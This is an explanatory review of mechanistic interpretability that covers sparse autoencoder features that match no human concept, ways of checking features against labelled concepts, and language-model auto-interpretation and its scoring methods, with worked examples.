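# Interpreting learned features that match no concept humans already have

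## Dictionary features and what it means to match no human concept

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. A network turns an input, such as a sentence, an image or a protein sequence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large set of units and rebuilds each list by activating only a few of them. Researchers call the units features and the full set a dictionary.

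Many features have a plain meaning, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. Unmatched features are active on many inputs, but no existing label or description predicts which ones. Such a feature may be an artifact of the method, a familiar concept that is hard to recognize, or a regularity that people have not noticed. The claim that it is real, meaning that it reflects something in the model and not an accident of fitting the SAE, is easily confused with the claims that it is useful for some task or new to people. A real feature may have no use, and a useful one may track something people already know.

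### Activations, directions and mixed neurons

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one vector per token. Each number in the vector comes from one neuron, so the obvious way to interpret the layer is to find what makes each neuron's number large.

The plan mostly fails. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons and found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this, active on several things that appear unrelated, are polysemantic. They are common. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured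 more than half the variance for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports mixed behaviour even in the neurons most salient for a particular concept. (There is dissent: Nick Cammarata argued in 2026 that many neurons that look mixed in fact detect one coherent pattern.)

If single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, directions might be a better one. A direction is a list of weights, one for each neuron. Multiplying an activation vector by this list entry by entry and adding the results gives how strongly the vector points along the direction. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Because most features are absent from most inputs, they seldom interfere with one another. On this view, each neuron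 contributes to many directions, so its activity reflects a mix of features.

Polysemanticity is an observation, though, and superposition is one explanation of it. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example of polysemanticity without superposition. Four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each is followed by a different next token. The model has one neuron that can only be on or off. If it turns on for A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

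### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary. It then tries to rebuild x from those strengths. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the two steps are:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E, the encoder, is a table of weights that gives each feature a score. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The result z is the list of feature strengths, usually much longer than x. D, the decoder, holds one direction per feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction: each direction times its strength, added together. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

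loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, grows with feature strength, so it pushes most features to zero, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Training uses no labels for concepts such as Korean text or citations.

For example, a layer with two neurons could have a dictionary of three features, with directions (0.6, 0.8) for Korean text, (0.6, −0.8) for citations and (−1, 0) for HTTP requests. Suppose the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. If a Korean token produces x = (1.2, 1.6), the first neuron alone cannot identify it, because an equally strong citation would produce (1.2, −1.6). The encoder separates the two cases by using both neurons. Its score is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0 for Korean, 0.72 − 1.28 = −0.56 for citations and −1.2 for HTTP requests. ReLU sets the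 negative scores to zero, leaving z = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which equals x. There is no reconstruction error, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

Now suppose a Korean name appears in a bibliography, with Korean at strength 2 and citation at strength 1. The activation is (1.8, 0.8), and the scores are 1.72, 0.44 and −1.8. Both true features are on, but too weakly, because their directions interfere. The reconstruction is about (1.30, 1.02), with a squared error of 0.30 and a penalty of 0.22. The interference results from packing three features into two neurons, and it is tolerable only while features rarely occur together.

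TopK, a popular alternative, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest scores, setting the rest to zero. With k = 1, the bibliography example would lose its citation feature and the squared error would rise to 0.92. *ESSI* (2026), a paper on searching dictionaries by meaning, lists two other common variants. JumpReLU zeroes any score below a learned threshold, and Matryoshka SAEs learn features at several levels of detail.

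The choice among these variants affects what a researcher can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else, while TopK suits concepts that differ by angle and all need the same number of active features. In their experiments, the SAEs missed concepts that broke these assumptions. Some structure is also hard to represent with any list of single directions. For instance, certain models place the days of the week around a circle, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that SAEs cover such curved shapes with many small, partly redundant features. A researcher who examined one of these features would see only a fragment of the shape and might well fail to recognise it.

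Real dictionaries are much larger than the toy. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and some of the features stopped activating during training. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (first released in 2024), Templeton (2026) applied the method to Anthropic's much larger Claude 3 Sonnet and described the resulting set of features as incomplete. So a dictionary describes a model only partially, and the form of the description depends on the tool used to produce it.

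### Reading a feature from its examples

After training, the features have index numbers but no names. To interpret one, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records how strongly the feature activates on each token, and reads the passages where it activates most strongly. If those passages have something in common, the researcher hypothesizes that the feature represents it.

Feature 3450 in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096 features responded most strongly to Arabic script. To test whether it detected that script, they wrote a rule that scored each token by how likely it was to be Arabic script, which was easy because the script occupies fixed blocks of the Unicode character table. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was only 25% when the feature was barely active, but 98% when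 its strength was above 5. Someone who read only the top examples would have thought the feature was more specific to Arabic script than it was.

They also checked for misses and found that the feature was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", while a different Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places. The feature's strength correlated with the rule at 0.74 across 40 million tokens. When they set the feature to zero inside the model, predictions of Arabic text got worse, so the feature contributed to those predictions.

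This is careful evidence, but Bricken and colleagues say they picked features that were easy to analyse, and they had no comparably simple rule for a feature about fantasy games. A more important limitation is that the procedure starts with a person who looks at some passages and thinks "Arabic". A reader who had never seen the script could still have noticed that the characters looked alike, but people may not notice any similarity when the property is more abstract. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a researcher who knows little physics studying a direction that tracks the entropy of a gas. Its value rises both when the system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. The researcher concludes that the direction must be polysemantic, though it tracks a single quantity defined in any thermodynamics textbook.

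### What machines represent and what humans represent

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures what machines represent and what humans represent as two overlapping circles, M and H. The overlap, M∩H, contains what both represent, H−M contains what only humans represent, and M−H contains what only machines represent. Features that match no human concept are interesting because some of them might belong to M−H.

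Kim presented the picture at a machine learning conference in 2022. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she placed in M−H the 37th move of a 2016 game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which commentators called very strange and which turned the game. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) compared M−H to the Korean word *jeong*, a slow-growing affection somewhere between liking and love, which she could not explain without also teaching her listeners something about Korean culture. She blamed the failure of a series of explanation methods on the habit of pretending that M and H are the same. One family of methods, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to a decision, gave nearly indistinguishable pictures for a trained network and for one with randomised weights. This result is strong evidence against those methods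 but weaker evidence for M−H, because a method can fail to reflect what a network has learned even when the network has learned nothing strange.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a study of chess concepts in AlphaZero, interpret M−H broadly to include new connections between old concepts as well as new concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, focus on the overlap, M∩H. They expect that most of what seems to belong there would, on close inspection, differ between people and machines. Their example is a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 and labelled "sentiment". It tracked sentiment fairly well, but the familiar label can lead people to stop looking for ways in which the neuron differs from the human concept.

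Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measure this kind of near miss by defining a human concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. Interpreting a feature then means comparing the two sets. On this view every feature has a concept of its own, and "polysemantic" means only that no single human concept matches it. They tested 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, using simple concepts such as "starts with b". For each letter they took the narrowest feature that was active on 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these features came close to matching their letter. This is one model and one spelling task, but if concepts this simple have no closely matching feature, richer ones may not have one either.

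The picture has two weaknesses. First, H depends on whose concepts it includes, so entropy is in H for a physicist but not for the researcher in the story. Second, nobody can inspect M except through a tool such as an SAE, so a strange item in a dictionary may not reflect anything strange in the model.

Another argument is that the problem will go away, because larger models keep getting better at human tasks, which should shrink M−H. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this trend held while machines were catching up with people, and that systems which surpass people will widen the gap. Their reply is plausible for Go but much less clearly right for ordinary language, since language models learn from text that people wrote.

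### Four things that "unknown" can mean

Researchers who report that an SAE has found something unknown do not all mean M−H. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs do poorly against simpler methods when the concept is given in advance, and are most valuable for discovering unknown concepts. But by "unknown" they mean that the researcher could not have named the answer beforehand. The concept itself may be perfectly ordinary. At least four situations go by the same word:

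1. A familiar quantity in an unexpected role. Example: everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not have known that it predicts clicks on a headline.
2. A familiar concept whose annotation is missing. Example: a feature for DNA sequences is active on genuine sequences that the labelling rule overlooked.
3. A new combination that existing words can describe. Example: a feature is active on encoded strings, but only on those that decode to readable text.
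4. A pattern that nobody can yet describe. Example: a feature groups tokens around the letter b, and no rule that researchers have tried reproduces the grouping.

In the headline example, which Peng and colleagues offer as an illustration, the feature matches a concept humans already have, because "surprise" describes it well. The discovery is a fact about headlines rather than a new concept.

When annotations are missing, the feature looks wrong. Bricken and colleagues' rule for DNA matched only unbroken runs of the letters A, T, C and G. Their DNA feature was also active on sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases, which the rule counted as errors. Someone had to look at these supposed errors to see that the rule was at fault and that the concept was already in H.

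New combinations are closer to what Schut and colleagues meant by new connections between old concepts. Zhang and colleagues found some by taking the inputs on which two features were both active. One feature covered forms of "add" and another covered verbs related to sorting, and they overlapped on "add", "insert" and "delete". No single English word names that group, but a short description picks it out with an F1 score of 0.94 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Zhang and colleagues could not identify a meaning for other overlaps, despite 18-fold co-activation.

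That leaves the patterns without a description, which depend on what counts as a description. Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long enough description may exist for any concept. Kim similarly concedes that players might explain move 37 in retrospect, over pages of detail, but says they do not know how to generalise it. A useful test is whether a description predicts new instances. Descriptions of the feature for b fail this test. The feature is active on words that start with b, but also on "getBean" and "listBox", and "the letter near the start" is a rough description at best. One rule for it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but an F1 of only 0.55 over the whole vocabulary. Move 37 is the more famous example but in one respect the weaker one, because Hewitt and colleagues only infer that a general concept lay behind it.

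A feature that seems to match no human concept can suddenly turn out to match one. Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with 64 plain characters. One responded more to letters and another to digits, but the third had no obvious rule. Then they noticed that the third feature responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They decoded the feature's top examples and found stretches of ordinary text. The pattern had been hard to see because the text is readable only after decoding, which works in blocks of four characters.

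## Checking features against known concepts, and what the check misses

Bricken and colleagues wrote their rules for Arabic script and DNA by hand, one feature at a time. That is too slow for a dictionary of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a program search labelled data for the label that best fits each feature. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach for networks that classify images, before the current work on SAEs.

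### How matching works

Bau and colleagues began with the labels. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, with nearly 1,200 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Every label corresponds to an English word, such as "cat" or "leg", and most labels mark individual pixels. They then ran the images through a network and recorded how active each unit was at each location. (A unit here is a filter that scans the whole image, roughly the counterpart of a neuron.)

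A unit's activity is a number, whereas a label is either present or absent. To compare the two, Bau and colleagues gave each unit a threshold that its activity exceeded at only 0.5% of locations. They then measured how far the region above the threshold coincided with the region of each label, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them)

IoU ranges from 0 for regions that never overlap to 1 for identical regions. Each unit kept the label with the highest IoU if that IoU exceeded 0.04.

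That cut-off is very low. If two regions are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 means they share less than 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as unexplained and notes that even the best units displayed reached only about 0.30. Scores are low partly because a unit that is active at 0.5% of locations cannot cover a label that fills 10% of them, so its IoU with that label cannot exceed 0.05 even if it is active only inside the labelled region. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of matches but not the ranking of the networks. The cut-off is therefore good enough for comparing networks, but passing it is weak evidence that a unit represents the labelled concept.

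Many later studies use precision, recall and F1 instead. Precision is the share of a feature's active inputs that carry the label. Recall is the share of labelled inputs on which the feature is active. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

IoU and F1 put the candidate labels in the same order, because on the same data F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

### When the labels are incomplete

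Suppose a feature is active on 100 sites in a set of proteins, and a database labels 60 of those sites and no others. The feature's precision is 0.60, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.75. This score is fair if the other 40 sites are mistakes. But proteins commonly have genuine sites that nobody has annotated yet. If the 40 sites are of this kind, the feature is perfect and still scores 0.75, because the calculation counts a missing label as a negative.

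Incomplete labels cause a worse problem when the check compares features, because it can select the wrong one. Suppose a second feature is active on only the 60 labelled sites. Its F1 is 1, so it ranks above the first feature, which is active on all 100 sites. But if the other 40 sites are genuine, the second feature misses 40% of the real cases. With complete labels, its F1 would be 0.75 and the first feature's would be 1.

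A coherent feature scores lowest when no label exists for the property it tracks. A third feature, for example, might be active on 100 sites that share a real property no database records. If the best available label covers 60 sites and includes three of these by chance, F1 is 2 × 3 / (100 + 60), or about 0.04. A feature active on 100 random sites could easily get the same score. F1 therefore can't distinguish an unfamiliar regularity from noise, which is a serious limitation for anyone studying unmatched features.

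Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden would score badly, and this seems to have happened often in their own data. They showed people the image patches that most activated each unit and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. Among the units that people could interpret, human-written phrases passed this test for 82% of units in the first layer and 91% in the fifth, while the automatic labels passed for only 37% and 71%. In the first layer, Broden's colours and textures described only a minority of these units well, although people could put the meaning of the rest into words.

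Another of their experiments shows that a layer can score low without lacking information. They applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, since a network can undo it and classify images exactly as well as before. But the number of distinct labels that matched some unit fell by 80%.

### Concept-based tests for SAEs

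*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of check to more than 200 SAEs for language models. Six of its eight tests need a concept or topic chosen in advance. Sparse probing, for example, takes a concept such as sentiment, finds the feature whose average strength differs most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier on that feature alone. High accuracy means that the SAE has isolated the concept in a single feature.

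Other tests change the features and measure the effect. One starts from a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession, removes a few features related to gender, and measures whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. Another edits the features for Paris so that the model places the city in Japan, and checks that it still predicts French as the language spoken there.

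Network Dissection looks for a label that fits a given unit, while sparse probing starts from a label and looks for a matching feature. In sparse probing, a feature that fits none of the chosen concepts therefore goes unscored and unexamined. Karvonen and colleagues state that their concept-based tests examine only a fraction of each SAE's features.

The choice of concepts can also affect which SAEs people build. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly worse than TopK SAEs but came first on five of the eight tests at the usual levels of sparsity, so a researcher who trusts the benchmark will prefer them. That is sensible for concepts like those on the list, but we don't know whether the same design is best for anything else. Even the advantage on the gender and profession test disappeared in a smaller model, Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think smaller models represent such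 concepts more weakly.

### How the search favours familiar features

Matching features against a set of labels favours familiar concepts before anyone interprets the results. The search can find only concepts that have labels. Ranking by score then puts the features that best match those concepts at the top, and papers tend to show these features. Bau and colleagues, for instance, illustrated each network with its highest-scoring matches.

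In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) describe a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracks whether a review is positive or negative. They wanted a model that represented sentiment well, so they trained one on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a classifier to labelled reviews, with a penalty that favoured using few units, and found that one of the model's 4,096 units provided most of the predictive power. On film reviews, this unit alone was 92.3% accurate, against 92.9% for all 4,096 together. When they fixed its value at positive or negative, the model wrote mostly reviews with that sentiment.

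The unit is real and useful, but it was hardly a surprise discovery. The training text, the labels and the penalty all pointed towards a compact representation of sentiment. A search that starts from sentiment labels could not have revealed what the other 4,095 units track. (Hewitt and colleagues propose new words partly as a guard against this kind of confirmation bias.)

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) took concepts such as king safety and mobility from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more, including forks and pins. For each concept they trained a linear probe, which predicts the concept from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. After ten layers, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above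 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A few concepts could barely be predicted from any layer.

This is better evidence than the sentiment neuron that networks arrive at human concepts by themselves. But McGrath and colleagues conceded that the method could overlook anything missing from their list and bias their understanding towards what was on it. They therefore tried a search without labels, which split the activations of each of 20 layers into 36 factors. They could explain some of these, including one that counted how many opposing pieces could move to each square, but most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. They put all 720 online, but the paper illustrates the ones they could interpret, and its title and abstract are about human knowledge.

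McGrath and colleagues also found that a poor match can be informative. Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong, they found 12 that the probe rated far more favourably for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, Black's queen could be taken. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to account for such captures because its search handles exchanges of pieces separately, but AlphaZero's network does. A measure of the probe's average accuracy would have counted these positions as errors. McGrath and colleagues warn that most errors are probably just failures of the probe.

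### Known concepts as a calibration test

Looking for known concepts is still useful, because a method that cannot find heads and fins in pictures of fish should not be trusted to find something new. McGrath and colleagues similarly argued that if AlphaZero had shown no trace of human concepts, further study would have been unlikely to yield much. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) built a controlled experiment on this idea. They withheld known concepts from the SAE's training and checked whether the SAE found them.

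They studied DINOv3, an image model trained without human labels. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on its activations for patches of ordinary photographs, then tested the SAEs on ADE20K, a separate collection with 151 labelled classes such as "person" and "toilet". For each class, they picked the single feature that predicted it best and computed its average precision (AP), which is high when the patches that activate the feature most strongly belong to the class. They compared the SAEs with three older ways of breaking up activations: k-means, which sorts patches into clusters, and PCA and SemiNMF, which describe each patch as a sum of components.

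| Method | Mean AP | Share of classes with AP of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| ReLU SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.389 | 57.6% |

The SAEs clearly did better, though k-means beat the ReLU SAE on another measure, the purity of each feature's top 16 patches. An SAE trained on 56,300 images recovered seven of ten annotated fish body parts by the same standard.

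The butterfly experiment is closer to real research. Some subspecies of *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists have spent decades working out small differences in their wings. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 *Heliconius* images and ranked the features by how well they separated the two subspecies in a mimic pair:

selectivity = 2 × |p − ½|

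Here p is the probability that the feature is stronger in a random image of one subspecies than in a random image of the other. The ranking needs subspecies labels but no list of traits. A co-author who knows these butterflies then inspected the top five features for each of three pairs. In every pair, at least three of the five, including the highest-ranked, were known diagnostic traits. One feature, which tracked the shape of the rays on the hindwing, also helped to expose a labelling error, because its top *melpomene* image showed an *erato*.

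So the method can find fine visual detail that experts care about, but it is less clear how well it finds traits that nobody knows. Picking one feature for each ADE20K class evaluates at most 151 of 16,384 features, less than 1%. Beattie and colleagues also used labels from another part of ADE20K to choose among SAEs with different settings, and a search for unknown traits would have no such labels. Most importantly, the SAE recovered common fish parts much better than rare ones. Traits that biologists have missed may well be rare or faint, so the method is probably worst at finding the traits that would be most valuable to discover.

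In some butterfly pairs, one or two of the top five features separated the subspecies without matching a known trait. These features could be new traits, or something trivial such as a difference in how people photographed the specimens. In a rediscovery study, either can only count as a miss. Beattie and colleagues leave the search for new traits to future work.

### Are SAEs better at finding unknown concepts?

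An SAE can have a feature for a known concept without being the best tool for detecting it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE features with five standard methods that use a language model's activations directly. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising basketball players by name or telling which headlines ran on the front page. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new data, as a practitioner might. When they added SAE classifiers to the options, this procedure selected them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

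The SAEs did not help when data were scarce or one class was rare, and they did not beat ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. A feature for the phrase "living room" detected it nearly perfectly in English but did not activate on the French translation.

Peng and colleagues accept these results but think they concern the wrong task. An SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activation, so once someone has named a concept, a classifier that uses the activation directly should detect it better. However, the classifier cannot suggest which concept to look for, while an SAE supplies thousands of candidates. Their main example is a collection of news headlines with a measure of how much readers engaged with each. A researcher who already suspects that negative headlines get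 more engagement can test that directly, but one without a hypothesis can use an SAE to generate some.

Rajiv Movva and colleagues developed the procedure for this in 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. An SAE converts each headline's embedding, a vector that represents the whole text, into feature strengths.
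2. A statistical model selects the few features that best predict engagement.
3. A language model compares headlines that strongly activate a selected feature with headlines that do not activate it, and describes the difference. The description becomes a hypothesis.

By Peng and colleagues' account, this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of word sequences or simply prompting a language model, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. (Movva is joint first author of both papers, so an independent comparison would be valuable.)

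The argument is plausible, but the evidence for a sharp divide between known and unknown concepts is weaker than it looks. Peng and colleagues drew the distinction after the results were known, mainly from two papers with negative findings and two with positive ones. They also mention growing success with known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried something close to discovery, with mixed results.

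The researchers were working with CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to detect ungrammatical text but agreed only moderately with the labels. When the researchers read the sentences on which the two disagreed, they found that the feature was often right. A majority vote of three language models judged 25% of the labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the same labels. This is a real case of the protein example, in which a good feature looked mediocre because the labels were bad.

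Yet logistic regression also flagged ungrammatical sentences with the wrong label, once Kantamneni and colleagues checked. Similarly, in a collection of human and AI-written texts, an SAE feature for punctuation revealed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and a baseline later led to the same conclusion. Kantamneni and colleagues count this against SAEs. It seems fairer to rate the two methods as equal, because the SAE gave them the idea in both cases and it is easier to reproduce a discovery than to make one. The cases do show that such discoveries can be made without SAEs.

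The published examples pose a further difficulty for studying unmatched features, because they are "unknown" only in Peng and colleagues' sense, which allows the concept itself to be familiar. The features from the headline data include "how to" questions, protests and cats. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAEs to compare chatbots and reported, for example, that Grok-4 asks users for clarification more often than GPT-5 does.

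The procedure itself favours familiar concepts. Once a feature has a description, Peng and colleagues suggest relabelling the texts using that description instead of the feature's activations. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) likewise separates generating hypotheses from testing them. This is good practice because it catches unreliable features, but a feature that predicts engagement and resists description cannot pass, since it gets either no hypothesis or a wrong one that fails the test.

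A wrong description can also cause the check to miss a feature that matches a familiar concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated Italian from non-Italian examples almost perfectly, but the description they generated with the language model GPT-4o was that it represented the names of researchers and scientific authors.

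## How language models write and score feature explanations

GPT-4o's wrong label for the Italian feature came from auto-interpretation, the standard way of naming features at scale. A language model reads examples that activate a feature and writes a short explanation. A language model then scores the explanation by using it to predict where the feature is active. An explanation can mention things that nobody thought to annotate, because it doesn't have to come from a list of labels. But it is limited to what the model that writes it can notice in a few dozen snippets and put into a phrase.

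### From examples to an explanation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, using GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and score the explanations. In a summary of the same title, OpenAI reported that explanations for over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. It suggested that some neurons might respond to many unrelated things, and that others might represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for.

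*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the same procedure to SAE features. GPT-4 wrote each explanation from five of the 20 text fragments where the feature was most active. The weaker GPT-3.5 then predicted the feature's activity on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that many later studies use. It has three steps:

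1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature is active.
2. Show the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 activating snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a scorer together with other snippets, and measure how well the scorer predicts the feature's activity.

Explaining a million features this way costs about $200, not including scoring. The prompt includes instructions to skip uninformative examples and not to list alternatives, so every feature gets one confident phrase as its label, even if it matches no human concept or its examples have nothing in common. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the language model Pythia-6.9B. The feature's strongest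 examples were "in JDK", a character that does not display, and part of the name of a Python function. Its description begins "Various types of punctuation and grammatical elements".

### Three ways to score an explanation

Simulation is the method of Bills and colleagues. The scorer receives the explanation and a text, and predicts the feature's strength at every token. The score is the correlation between the true strengths a and the simulated strengths s:

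r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

The sums run over all tokens, and ā and s̄ are averages. A score of 1 means the simulated strengths rise and fall exactly in line with the true ones, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Suppose a feature is active on idioms, and the test consists of two short texts, "he was over the moon" and "the moon rose". The scorer simulates the feature from a good explanation and from a bad one:

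| | he | was | over | the | moon | the | moon | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from "idioms" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from "the night sky" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

For "idioms", r = 100 / √(92 × 120), or about 0.95. For "the night sky", the wrong explanation, r = 40 / √(92 × 150), or about 0.34. On the idiom text alone, "the night sky" would have scored 0.71, so a wrong explanation can score well on a test that contains little inactive text.

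Simulation is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer sees a snippet and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the snippet carry marks, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Balanced accuracy summarises the answers:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating snippets accepted + share of inactive snippets rejected)

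If a scorer accepts 17 of 20 activating snippets and rejects 4 of 5 inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.85 + 0.80), or 0.825. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right on 20 of the 25 snippets, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues estimated what each method costs when Llama 3.1 70B does the scoring. They also compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 explanations.

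| Method | Task for the scorer | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the strength at every token | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
| Detection | Judge whether a snippet activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens fit | $676 | 0.69 |

In one set of tests, the median explanation scored about 0.75 on detection and fuzzing, while randomly assigned explanations scored about 0.51. The same explanation can score very differently depending on the method. One that began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the marked verbs fitted, but 0.43 on detection, because so many sentences contain such a verb. The explanation for a web address feature scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily recognise a web address, but the explanation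 did not specify which part of the address activates the feature.

### Explainers that experiment

An explainer that only reads examples has to guess which of their shared properties activates the feature. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the explainer, GPT-5, proposes four explanations, writes a test sentence for each, and receives the feature's measured activity on that sentence. It then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation and tries again. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, labelled one feature as English contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activity, and narrowed the explanation to "can't".

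Han and colleagues measured whether new sentences written from an explanation activate the feature (generative accuracy) and whether the explanation predicts activity on existing text (predictive accuracy). The most striking result came from a late layer of GPT-OSS-20B, where generative accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.67 and predictive accuracy from 0.52 to 0.68. Most of the predictive gains were smaller, and one layer showed none. They tested only ten features per layer, so individual figures are noisy. But the pattern makes sense, because a label that is too broad can still predict activity on existing text fairly well, while many new sentences written from it will fail to activate the feature.

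*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar system that also searches for features to explain. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) instead give an agent a concept and ask it to find the best feature for that concept among more than 131,000, so a feature that matches no human concept can never be the right answer.

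Some explainers, once trained, describe a feature from its direction, without examples. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) inserted the direction into a language model in place of a word and trained the model to produce the feature's Neuronpedia label. For features held out of training, Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions got slightly higher simulation scores than the Neuronpedia labels (0.45 against 0.43). Llama-3.1-8B also described its own features better than the larger Llama-3.1-70B described them. That gap nearly closed once Li and colleagues aligned the larger model's activations with the smaller one's, so the advantage may come largely from similar internal representations.

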